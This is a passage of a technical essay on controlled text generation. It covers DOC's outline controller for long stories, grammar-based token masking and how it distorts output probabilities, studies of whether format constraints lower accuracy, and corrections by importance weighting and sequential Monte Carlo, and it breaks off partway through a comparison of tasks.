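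Other parts of the argument depend on the models of 2022. Re3 drafted with the original GPT-3 and DOC with OPT-175B, a similar open model from Meta. Neither model was trained to follow instructions, so an outline item in the prompt was only more text to continue from. The instruction-trained models of the time were no better for this purpose. An early InstructGPT often repeated sections of the prompt, and a later version had trouble writing more than 600 or 700 words and tended to summarize. Current models can write far longer texts and read the whole story so far.

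Re3 omitted outline events partly because it moved to the next outline point after four passages, whether or not the event had happened. This cause was unrelated to control strength. A program that moved on only after the event had happened would probably have omitted fewer events with the same prompt and rerankers.

Even current models follow prompts less reliably as the number of constraints grows. However, a story system can give the model one part of the outline at a time. DOC requires each passage to cover one event, along with any change of place or new character, which is a short list compared with those in the benchmarks that show the decline.

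### The detailed controller

DOC first expands the outline into a tree three levels deep. Most items get two or three sub-items, so three top-level points lead to between 12 and 27 items at the lowest level, called leaves. DOC then writes a passage of variable length for each leaf. In one outline, the top-level point is that a woman gives up on marriage when her partner's former girlfriend returns. In the sub-items, she overhears a conversation, confronts him, leaves him and decides that she is better off alone.

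The detailed controller is a FUDGE predictor that takes its constraint as an ordinary English sentence. To build it, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350m, a 350-million-parameter model, to judge whether the beginning of a passage matches a summary. They used a version of InstructGPT to summarise passages from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories. Each passage paired with its own summary was a positive example. For negative examples, they paired passages with summaries from elsewhere in the same story, so that the predictor could not succeed just by recognising the characters.

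These examples taught the predictor too little about long passages. Every passage matched its summary either throughout or not at all, so a good opening was enough for a high score, even if the model later strayed from the summary. Yang and colleagues therefore cut some matching passages at a sentence boundary and continued them with text from another part of the story. They labeled any prefix that ran past the cut as a negative example. They also paired wrong openings with right continuations, to teach the predictor to raise its score when a passage returned to the subject.

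FUDGE's formula requires a prediction about the base model's own continuations. DOC's predictor was instead trained on other writers' stories, and the label for a spliced passage changes at the splice, so its score is closer to a measure of whether the text is on topic now.

For each outline item, the strength of the guidance starts at 0 and rises by 3 with every 64-token passage, up to a maximum of 10. Guidance raises the predictor's output for each token to the power of this strength. If the predictor gives one token 0.6 and another 0.5, guidance multiplies the odds between them by 1.7 at strength 3 and by 6.2 at strength 10. Guidance toward a change of setting is half as strong as guidance toward the event, and guidance toward a new character is a fifth as strong. The program moves to the next outline item after eight passages, or sooner if the two rerankers' scores pass a threshold and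 another passage does not improve them.

DOC writes the first passage for each outline item using prompting and reranking alone. If the event doesn't appear, DOC adds token-level guidance and strengthens it the longer the event is missing. This was meant to let the model be inventive whenever the plain prompt works.

The controller also affects what the prompt can contain. Telling the model what happens next in the story helps it write a transition, but when Yang and colleagues tried this in Re3, the model wrote the later events too early. Because the controller steered the text towards the current outline item, they could include the next one in the prompt.

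### What the human evaluations isolate

Yang and colleagues compared DOC with Re3 on 20 stories. Both systems used OPT-175B and started from the same premise, characters, setting and top-level outline. Three annotators read each pair of passages, which were 1,000 to 1,500 words long and written for the same top-level outline item. For each quality, they decided whether one passage was better, both were good or neither was. The researchers then ran the same test on 10 stories, comparing DOC with versions that had one component removed. The table shows the percentage of passages that annotators credited with each quality, with the full DOC system first.

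| DOC compared with | Relevant to outline | Coherent | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re3 | 65.3 / 37.1 | 67.6 / 45.1 | 60.1 / 39.4 |
| DOC without the detailed outline | 64.7 / 41.2 | 73.5 / 61.8 | 66.7 / 57.8 |
| DOC without the controller | 73.5 / 52.0 | 70.6 / 62.7 | 50.0 / 58.8 |

The percentages are meaningful only within each comparison of two systems. DOC's relevance score rose from 65.3 to 78.9 when it was compared with a much weaker system. Annotators also disagreed a lot. In the comparison with Re3, their agreement was 0.24 for relevance, 0.19 for coherence and 0.15 for interest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

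DOC's large gains over Re3 don't settle the question of control strength, because the two systems differ in both the outline and the controller. A more detailed outline improves the prompt, which could raise relevance even if the controller left token probabilities unchanged. DOC also tracks settings, writes shorter passages and waits for each event to occur before moving on.

Removing only the controller is a cleaner test of token-level guidance, because both versions have the detailed outline, the structured prompt and the rerankers. Adding token-level guidance to prompting and reranking raised relevance from 52.0 to 73.5, a statistically significant gain. The differences in coherence and interest were not significant.

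Top-level items are broad, so Yang and colleagues also checked the outline's leaves. One annotator per leaf judged whether its event happened in the corresponding passage or an adjacent one. The controller raised the share of events that happened from 37.8% to 58.5%, which cut omissions by a third.

This is evidence that guidance can add something to prompting and reranking, but two details of the design may exaggerate the benefit. The version without the controller kept the next outline item in its prompt. Yang and colleagues had already found that this causes trouble when nothing keeps the model on the current item, so a prompt written for use without a controller might have done better. The stories written without the controller were also longer, at 4,190 words compared with 3,527, because their weaker passages less often met the threshold for moving on to the next item.

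The experiment did not equalise running time either. DOC took two to three times as long as Re3 to write a story, which Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to unoptimised code. A version without guidance could have used that time to generate more drafts. If each attempt at a leaf succeeds 37.8% of the time and attempts are independent, a perfect judge picking from two attempts would succeed 61% of the time, slightly more than the controller achieved. The actual figure would be lower, because attempts at the same leaf tend to fail together and DOC's reranker is far from perfect. Still, reranking could in principle produce a gain of this size, and the ablation doesn't show that guidance was the most efficient way to get it.

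### What the controller could not do

With the controller on, the stories still missed more than 40% of the leaves. If each leaf were followed or missed independently, only about one story in 600 would follow a whole 12-leaf outline. Yang and colleagues suggest that some leaves were vague or made little sense where they appeared, which no amount of control can fix. They suggest that the guidance was too weak for other leaves, but strengthening it made the text narrow and repetitive.

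Writers who used both systems noticed the same trade-off. Twenty people each wrote a premise, spent up to 15 minutes editing the outline, and read the stories DOC and Re3 made from it. They found DOC's passages closer to their intentions in 80% of cases and Re3's in 17%. But one writer complained of repetitive dialogue and a strange focus on an iPod, and enjoyed Re3's story more. In the ablation, the version without the controller also scored higher for interest, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone who wants a surprising story may prefer less control than someone who has planned every scene.

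The other obstacle was access to the model. GPT-3's public interface let a program change token probabilities only by resubmitting the whole prompt after every token, which was too slow and expensive, so DOC used OPT-175B. According to the instructions for DOC's code, reproduced in *doc story generation rwkv test1*, using GPT-3 requires turning the controller off, and users can expect noticeably less faithful stories. The problem soon got worse because, as Yang (2023) observed in *Controlling Long-Form Large Language Model Outputs*, companies were increasingly putting the strongest models behind private interfaces.

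### Long stories in 2025 and 2026

Most later systems do not change token probabilities. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) finds that prompting-only methods now predominate in story research. Many of them keep the outline and add memory. In *Long Story Generation via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory* (2025), for example, several agents extend the outline in rounds. A long-term store keeps important facts, and a short-term store holds the last two rounds of text. A final stage checks the ending against the original outline.

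*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) extends this approach to 100,000 words with a system called NSTAgent. A model plans the chapters, and the plan is then fixed. The prompt for each chapter contains the full outline and a structured record of the characters' current situations, past events and unresolved plot threads, such as an unexplained clue. The model can search or reread earlier chapters, and it updates the record after finishing each new one. The program enforces only length, using a simple form of rejection with feedback. It rejects any chapter outside the permitted range, reports the actual word count and has the model try again.

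Wan and Chen tested stories of about 10,000 words. The systems they compared included DOME, an older system that plans from an outline and stores facts in a knowledge graph, and a simpler method that gives the model the outline and a running summary. A language model counted contradictions per 10,000 words, and a separate test measured writing quality.

| Method | Contradictions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Quality, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Contradictions, GPT-5.6 Luna | Quality, GPT-5.6 Luna |
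|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| DOME | 16.8 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Outline and running summary | 9.2 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| NSTAgent | 6.4 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 9.3 |

A single prompt beat DOME on both models and both measures. *ConWriter* (2026) reports a similar result for stories of 3,000 to 3,500 words, with Qwen3.5-Plus getting a contradiction score of 0.17 with a direct prompt and 0.85 with DOME. Pipelines designed around the weaknesses of older models can evidently hold back newer ones. Structure can still help, though. In the same tests, GPT-5's score fell from 0.31 with a direct prompt to 0.07 with ConWriter, which tracks the story's state and checks its consistency. And when Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words in one go, only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts came within 20% of that length, compared with 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

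Other groups use training to do what DOC did with control. Wan and Chen describe LongWriter, which learns from synthetic long texts, and LongWriter-Zero, which uses reinforcement learning. *TaleFrame* (2025) fine-tunes models to write from structured descriptions of characters, events and relationships. DOC's developers also moved towards training, at least for the planning stage, which had needed hundreds or thousands of language model calls per plot. In *Long-form Story Generation and Evaluation*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt that stage on the open model Llama 2, generated about 13,000 plots and used them to train a single model that was more than ten times faster. But training has not made outlines obsolete, and *UniCreative* (2026), which itself uses reinforcement learning, still calls structured guidance indispensable for long stories.

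There is also an argument against enforcing outlines too strictly. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) argues that systems like DOC let early mistakes spread and that a rigid outline makes complex revisions difficult. Yang and colleagues had seen the first problem when errors in a detailed outline led to a series of errors in the draft, and a stronger controller would make the draft follow a bad outline more closely.

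None of this shows how well current models follow a detailed outline without guidance. Wan and Chen measured contradictions and quality, and a story can be consistent and well written while skipping half its planned events. No published study appears to repeat DOC's controller test on a current model. A fair test would need an open-weight model, a prompt tuned separately for each version, equal computing time and a count of the outline leaves that made it into the story. The controller would probably add less today, because a model that follows instructions should miss fewer events without it, but nobody seems to have measured how much less.

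The closest recent experiment tried to change the kind of events in a story rather than enforce particular ones. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* added the direction found by its predictor of relationship-changing events between characters to the model's activations at every token, with no outline in the prompt. In 100 stories per setting from OLMo-3.1-32B, this raised or lowered the share of such events as intended, but only at high strengths and with some loss of quality. In a pilot with 30 stories per setting, the same procedure failed to control Gemma-4-31B, even though Gemma's activations had predicted upcoming events better than OLMo's. An accurate predictor therefore doesn't guarantee control, although DOC's controller might not fail in the same way because it acts on token probabilities instead of activations.

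## Masking tokens that would break a rule

DOC needed a learned predictor to judge half-written passages, but an ordinary program is enough for a prefix-checkable rule. For example, a JSON object has to start with an opening brace, so a reply that begins with "Sure" has already failed. Token masking runs such a program at every sampling step to mark the next tokens that the rule still allows. The sampler then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens to sum to one.

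The rescaling divides each allowed token's probability by the local pass mass, which is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, "Here" 0.3 and the opening brace 0.1. If only the brace is allowed, the local pass mass is 0.1, and the brace's probability rises from 0.1 to 1.

### Building the mask

The computation needed to mask tokens depends on how much the checker has to store. A regular expression, such as the pattern for a date, converts into a machine with a fixed number of states, and software can list the allowed tokens for each state before generation begins. Brackets nested to any depth need more memory, because the parser has to track every bracket still open. Context-free grammars describe such structures, including most of the syntax of programming languages. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) notes that for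 deterministic grammars, which let a parser read text from left to right without trying alternatives, software can keep the mask up to date in time proportional to the length of the text.

Many JSON schemas, which specify an object's fields and the type of each value, compile in the same way. Tools such as Outlines and vLLM enforce them by masking. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), the benchmark JSONSchemaBench tests such tools on 10,000 real schemas.

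A model's tokens rarely match the symbols of a grammar. Özgü and colleagues give the example of a model writing the operator "bvand" in pieces. After "bv", the parser has not advanced because the operator is incomplete. A second component, the lexer, records that "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor" are still possible.

Some rules don't fit into a grammar. TOML, a format for configuration files, forbids setting the same key twice, so whether a key is valid depends on all the earlier ones. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-2.5-32B write 1,000 TOML documents. Without a mask, 102 were invalid, 66 of them because of conflicting keys. Masking with a complete grammar reduced the number of invalid documents to about 66.

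Type rules in programming languages are even harder to enforce, and they matter more than syntax. Biagiola and colleagues cite an estimate that type errors make up about 94% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript. The type checker they tested examines one candidate token at a time. The sampler draws a token, appends it to the program, and runs an incremental parser and type checker on the result. If either rejects the token, the sampler tries another. This gives the same probabilities as a full mask, but it can be slow when the checker rejects most of the likely tokens.

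### What masking guarantees

If the checker allows a token only when at least one valid text continues from it, every text that reaches its end is valid.

Masked output can still be invalid if a length limit cuts it off, for example before a JSON object's closing brace. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, masked the output of four models on competition mathematics and found between 90.8% and 98.0% of it valid. Cut-off answers are a likely reason for the rest. A provider's option to enforce a schema may also fail to guarantee valid output. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the share of GPT-5.4's outputs that passed the JSON check fell from 87% to 81% when providers enforced a schema on 115 tasks.

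The guarantee also fails if the checker only tests whether the output so far breaks a rule. A model filling in a sudoku can avoid every repeated digit and still reach a cell where all nine digits are forbidden. The local pass mass there is zero, so the sampler has to stop or backtrack.

### How masking changes the odds

In the five-digit task, the mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit because each can begin a valid string. The model picks between them with equal probability. After a leading 0, the mask removes every 1, so the model always completes 00000. That string therefore appears half the time, compared with 1 time in 17 under the target distribution. Each of the other sixteen valid strings appears 1 time in 32.

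A perfect future predictor would have prevented this by giving a leading 0 a score of 1/16. The mask only tracks whether a valid ending exists, so it treats the two digits the same.

The same calculation works for any constraint. Write α<sub>t</sub>(x) for the local pass mass at step t of a valid text x. Masking divides each of the text's token probabilities by the local pass mass at that step, so the probability of the whole text is

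$$Q(x)=\prod_t \frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\alpha_t(x)}=\frac{P(x)}{\prod_t \alpha_t(x)}$$

The target distribution divides the probability of every valid text by the same number, Z. Masking divides each text's probability by the product of that text's local pass masses, so it favours texts that pass through steps where most of the probability was on forbidden tokens. For 00000, the local pass masses are 1, ½, ½, ½ and ½. Their product is 1/16, so masking raises the string's probability from 1/32 to 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, the product is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32.

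The distance from the base distribution follows by taking logarithms, as Reddy and colleagues show:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{1}{\alpha_t(x)}\right]$$

Each step at which the mask removes probability adds to the total. In the five-digit task, the total is 2.77 nats for 00000 and zero for the other strings. The average is 1.39 nats, though the constraint required only 0.63. Over a long text, even small amounts add up. A local pass mass of 0.95 at each of 100 steps gives a total of 5.1 nats.

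Masking distorts the relative odds of valid texts only when the product of local pass masses differs from one valid text to another, so a large total does not prove distortion. For example, if every valid text must open with a brace to which the model gives a probability of 1%, the mask adds 4.6 nats at the first step, but it multiplies the probability of every valid text by the same factor and leaves their relative odds unchanged.

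### Dead ends

The ban on words longer than five letters shows how bad the difference can get. This example comes from *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a model has written "She took out a 30-yr fixed" and gives "mortg" a probability of 0.9 and "loan" 0.1. Neither is longer than five letters, so the mask allows both. After "mortg", however, the model gives "age" a probability of 0.999, which would make the word too long. The mask removes "age", so the model has to put a space or a full stop after the unfinished word.

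The sentence obeys the rule but is nonsense. If the two openings are otherwise equally easy to continue, the target distribution gives "mortg" a weight of 0.9 × 0.001 and "loan" a weight of 0.1, so "mortg" would appear less than 1% of the time. With masking, it appears 90% of the time. If the checker also required dictionary words, no token would be allowed after "mortg", unless the checker looked ahead and rejected "mortg" itself.

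The same thing happens in code completion. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example in which a model must complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The model's first choice, `matrix_rank`, no longer exists in that version. Its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is correct and had a probability of 19%. The mask allowed `matrix` because other, valid function names also start with it. Once the model had written `matrix_`, the mask removed `rank`, which held 99.6% of the probability, and the model wrote `matrix_power`, a function that does something else. The mask raised the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.2% to 57.7%. Under the target distribution, it would have been about half a percent, and that of `linalg.matrix_rank` a little under 50%.

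The next section covers methods that correct these odds by reweighting, resampling or backtracking.

### When the checker rejects valid text

A checker can also be too strict, and the mask then removes correct answers along with faulty ones. Biagiola and colleagues tested the TypeScript type checker on six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, using two sets of programming problems and three temperatures, and ran every problem ten times. Masking lowered the share of problems solved in all 24 combinations, and the drop was significant in 22. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the problems in one set without the mask and 72.3% with it.

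The checker does not support several ordinary features of the language, including calls to a function that the program defines further down. Without a mask, Gemma-2-2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them. One of these calls `isPalindrome` and defines it afterwards. With the mask on, the model wrote `is` and the checker ruled out the rest of the name, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

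The TypeScript result might reflect the difficulty of type checking in general, so Biagiola and colleagues repeated the test on TOML, where they could write a complete grammar and then remove parts of it. The table shows how often the output matched the reference document exactly.

| Mask | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
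| No comments allowed | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No space allowed before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the small model a great deal but didn't help the most capable model, because that model already made almost no syntax errors. Forbidding one optional space ruined the most capable model's output, and most of its runs timed out. The space has no meaning in TOML, but the model nearly always writes it. A grammar for a language model therefore has to accept the layouts the model usually writes, even if a shorter grammar describes the same data.

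Training can instead make the model more likely to write output that the checker accepts. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-32B for programs that passed the type checker, which raised its score with masking from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the mask. Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters on the models' own masked outputs, rewarding outputs to which the original model assigned high probability and from which it could reconstruct the input. Scores on three tasks were on average 9.8 points higher than with ordinary masking.

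### Do format rules make answers worse?

Masking divides a valid text's probability by numbers no larger than one, so it can't make any valid text less likely. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that applying a mask to the final answer never lowers the chance that the answer is correct. The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, that the constraint permits the correct answer, and that at least one token is always allowed. The result also holds when the model always picks the most probable token, because masking doesn't change an output whose tokens are all allowed.

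Several studies nevertheless find that masking makes answers worse, partly because of which answers they count. Reddy and colleagues gave six models problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions, and asked for a JSON object with a list of steps and an answer. The first two columns of figures include every correct answer, even if the JSON was broken, while the other three include only correct answers that were also valid.

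| Model | Plain prompt | JSON requested | JSON requested, valid only | Masked | Draft first, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
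| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Reddy and colleagues compare the second column with the fourth and find that masking lowers scores by 9 to 28 points. Asking for JSON lowers them by at most about 5, so they conclude that masking causes most of the drop. That is true for someone who could recover the answer from a broken JSON object. But for software that needs valid JSON, the relevant comparison is between the third column and the fourth, where masking does about as well as prompting or slightly better, consistent with the proof. Their results on other tasks are less clear. On symbolic word problems, masking scored lower than prompting for four of the six models, but the prompted models' instructions specified different markers around the answer than the grammar required, so the two settings were not fully matched.

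Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, also scored answers whether or not they parsed, but reached the opposite conclusion about the cause of the accuracy loss. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats, using the same prompt with and without masking. The request for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 already showed it without masking.

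Differences between models may explain much of the disagreement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a grammar lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B lost the least from masking in Reddy and colleagues' comparison, so the task and the schema must matter too. The loss on one system is a poor guide to the loss on another, so a team that plans to enforce a schema needs to measure accuracy with and without it on its own task.

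Lee and colleagues found that three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, did as well or better on average when asked for structured output. But masking tokens with an XML grammar cut GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra. Its accuracy did not fall with a JSON schema, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered structured output only in JSON.

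*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on turning 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. With a prompt alone, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. With an enforced schema, all were still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a half-hour meeting. Masking alone can't explain this, because a mask that accepted the correct entries would have left them unchanged if the prompt and sampler settings were the same. The compiled grammar may have rejected layouts that the validator accepted, such as different spacing or field order, much as the TOML grammar rejected a space.

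Ray's larger test used simple puzzles and three models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of correct answers that software could use was nearly the same, at 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it. One model, SmolLM2, became more accurate when the schema was enforced.

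Masking helps most clearly when the rule carries information about the answer. In one task, Nguyen and colleagues had models join the last letters of four names, so they restricted the answer to exactly four letters. Given the same reasoning, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 86.8% to 89.9%. Rules of this kind improved accuracy by up to 17.4% in their tests, while rules about format alone added less. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 100 JSON tasks. Every model did best with a mask built from the task's own schema, less well with one that enforced only JSON syntax, and worst with no mask.

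### Reasoning before the mask

A format can also prevent the model from working through a problem before it answers. Reddy and colleagues asked for the solution of 3(2x − 1) = 81 as a JSON object with a single answer field. The masked model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. If the answer is a single token, as in their simplified analysis, all the valid outputs share the same opening, so masking samples exactly from the target distribution. Rejection sampling would return 27 just as often, so the error doesn't come from distorted odds.

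The remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask afterwards. In Reddy and colleagues' draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first writes an ordinary answer, then writes the JSON object under the mask with that draft in its context. This beat plain masking for every model in the MATH500 table (last column). With the draft to copy from, the model also gives the required syntax a higher probability. For Llama-3.2-1B, the typical local pass mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

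Extra tokens explain only part of the gain. When both methods had 900 tokens in total, the draft still raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 6.4% to 15.8% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 28.6% to 32.2%. The second pass mostly copies the draft. In the four models examined, it kept only 73% to 84% of correct answers and almost never repaired a wrong one.

Lee and colleagues got similar results by having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single structured answer, with significant gains in 42 of 72 comparisons and losses in 2. Turning on the model's hidden reasoning raised accuracy more, by 9.2 points, but lowered it in 11 comparisons. Hidden reasoning did not help with writing tasks, where asking for LaTeX lowered quality by 5 to 16 points and a second call recovered much of the loss.

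A single call can handle both the reasoning and the formatting. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasons without a mask until it produces a trigger token, and the mask applies only to what follows. This added 5 to 20 tokens and made every output valid. However, when the trigger came too early and cut the reasoning short, accuracy on primary-school arithmetic fell by more than 30%. Reddy and colleagues found that masking only the answer still lowered a small reasoning model's score from 63.2% to 51.2%, compared with 62.6% when a second model did the formatting.

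Constraining a model's reasoning is riskier than constraining its answer. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition by 6.6%.

### Tone, topic and facts

Masking works only when some next token would make failure certain, which is rarely the case for constraints on tone or topic. A review that opens with a complaint can still turn out positive, so the checker has to allow every next token, the local pass mass stays at 1, and the mask has no effect. The checker could reject only the end token, which just makes the text longer.

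People sometimes ban a list of words to control tone, but this enforces a different rule. Banning "terrible" also blocks "not terrible at all", and a model can still write a scathing review without the word. Tone is also a matter of degree, whereas a mask either allows a token or forbids it. The future predictors described earlier are better suited to properties like tone because they can make a token less likely without ruling it out.

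A mask can limit which facts a model may state, but it can't ensure that the model picks the correct one. A schema can require that a field contain one of the names in a source document, but checking that the name is right requires understanding the document. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, all 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, yet none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. Enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of the values by −0.7 to +3.3 points in the three models tested.

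## Correcting token-level control with weights and resampling

Masking makes some valid texts too common, but the program can calculate by how much. It already computes the local pass mass at every step to rescale the probabilities, and the product of those masses shows how much masking inflated a text's probability. The program can therefore generate several masked drafts and use these products to choose among them, combining token-level control with the selection of finished drafts.

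### Importance weights

The standard tool for this is importance sampling. A program draws texts from a convenient distribution Q, then gives each text a weight equal to the probability it should have had, before rescaling, divided by the probability it did have. For a masked draft, this simplifies to

$$w(x)=\frac{P(x)\,c(x)}{Q(x)}=\prod_t \alpha_t(x)$$

In the five-digit task, 00000 has a weight of 1/16 and each of the other sixteen valid strings has a weight of 1. The masked model writes 00000 half the time, which contributes 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 to the average weight. The other strings together contribute 1/2 × 1 = 16/32. The weighted share of 00000 is therefore 1/17, as in the target distribution.

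The average weight is 17/32, which is the pass probability Z. The average weight equals Z for any constraint whose mask keeps every valid text possible, so masked drafts can estimate a pass probability too small to measure by counting passes. The estimate is unreliable if a few rare drafts account for most of the total weight.

To produce one text, the program writes N masked drafts and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. When N is small, the output only approximates the target distribution. With one draft, 00000 still appears 50% of the time, compared with 28% with two drafts, 10% with five, 7% with ten, and 5.9% under the target. If every draft is 00000, the program outputs it regardless of the weights.

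The correction is exact if the program keeps each masked draft with a probability equal to its weight and otherwise starts again. Since the average weight is Z, this takes 1/Z drafts on average, the same number as rejection sampling without a mask. The program can use fewer drafts by comparing them with one another, but some error remains.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Waiting until the end to apply the weights wastes computation. A draft that has just written "30-yr fixed mortg" under the ban on long words loses nearly all its weight at the next token, yet the program goes on to finish it. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the weights while the drafts are still growing. In the version that Loula and colleagues use, the program starts N empty drafts with equal weights and repeats three steps until all of them are finished:

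1. Extend each unfinished draft by one token, drawn under the mask.
2. Multiply each draft's weight by the local pass mass at that step.
3. Draw N drafts, with replacement, from the current N, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Then set all the weights equal.

The third step, resampling, tends to drop drafts with low weights and copy those with high ones. The copies then continue separately. In the five-digit task, with a very large number of drafts, half start with 0. After each later digit, resampling halves the odds of a leading 0, so the share of drafts that start with 0 falls to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17.

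Resampling also adds randomness and leaves several drafts with the same opening, so programs usually do it only when the weights have become uneven. They measure this with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten drafts with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one draft has a weight of 1 and the other nine have 0.01, the effective sample size is about 1.2, so the program should resample.

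Weights can also include checks that are too slow for a mask, because a mask requires checking every possible next token, while a weight requires only one check per draft. Loula and colleagues run unfinished Python programs on a test case and set the weight to zero if the program crashes. In that experiment, the drafts grow one line at a time because half a line of code can't run.

A program can also draw tokens without a mask if it multiplies the weight by the base probability of the chosen token divided by the probability with which it drew that token. For example, a FUDGE predictor could propose the tokens, and the weights would correct its errors as long as it never gave zero probability to a token that can occur under the target distribution. A predictor can also score the unfinished drafts directly. Researchers call such a predictor a twist function, and the ideal one gives the chance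 that the finished text will pass, which is also what FUDGE estimates.

### Checking only the tokens that come up

Masking takes little compute when software can compile the rule in advance. With an arbitrary checking program, it may require more than 100,000 checks per token. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which Lipkin and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids most of these checks. As in the TypeScript experiment, the sampler draws a token, checks it and tries another if it is invalid, which gives the same probabilities as a full mask. It also removes each rejected token, so it never draws the same invalid one twice.

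The program still needs the local pass mass for the weights, and it no longer knows which of the unchecked tokens are valid. It estimates the mass by continuing to draw, without the tokens it has already rejected, until it finds a valid token a second time. This second token serves only for the estimate, which is

$$\hat{\alpha}=\frac{1-\psi}{n+1}$$

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds.

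In the earlier example, the model had to open a JSON object but gave "Sure" a probability of 0.6, "Here" 0.3 and the brace 0.1. If the program rejects "Sure", accepts the brace, then rejects "Here" before drawing the brace again, the estimate is (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.13, when the true value is 0.1. Other runs would give estimates from 0.03 to 1, but the average over all possible runs is exactly 0.1. Sequential Monte Carlo remains valid with such estimates, although their noise makes the weights less precise.

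The number of checks depends on how far the constraint moves the next-token distribution. As with whole drafts, the distance is the negative log of the pass rate, here the local pass mass α, and rejection without removal needs 1/α draws on average. Removing rejected tokens makes the cost much lower in the usual hard case. An invalid token x gets checked only if it comes up before any valid one, so the expected number of checks in the first round is

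$$1+\sum_{x\ \text{invalid}}\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+\alpha}$$

If one invalid token has a probability of 0.99 and the valid tokens share the other 0.01, this takes about 2 checks instead of 100. If a thousand equally likely invalid tokens share the 0.99, it takes about 91. A step takes many checks when there are many invalid tokens, each with a probability comparable to that of all the valid tokens combined.

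A model that already tends to obey the rule has a local pass mass near 1 at most steps, so better models need fewer checks. On a task where Lipkin and colleagues could also compute the full mask, the method typically checked two or three tokens per step and generated a whole text about 50 times faster than with the mask. Their timings don't isolate the benefit of a better model, since the uncorrected version added about 0.03 seconds per text at every model size they tried.

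### Sample-and-verify against token-level control

Lipkin and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of the two approaches on hard constraints. They used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on five tasks:

- **Text-to-SQL:** writing a database query that returns the right result. The checker tests only syntax.
- **JSON:** writing a document that fits a schema. The checker can detect some violations before the document is complete.
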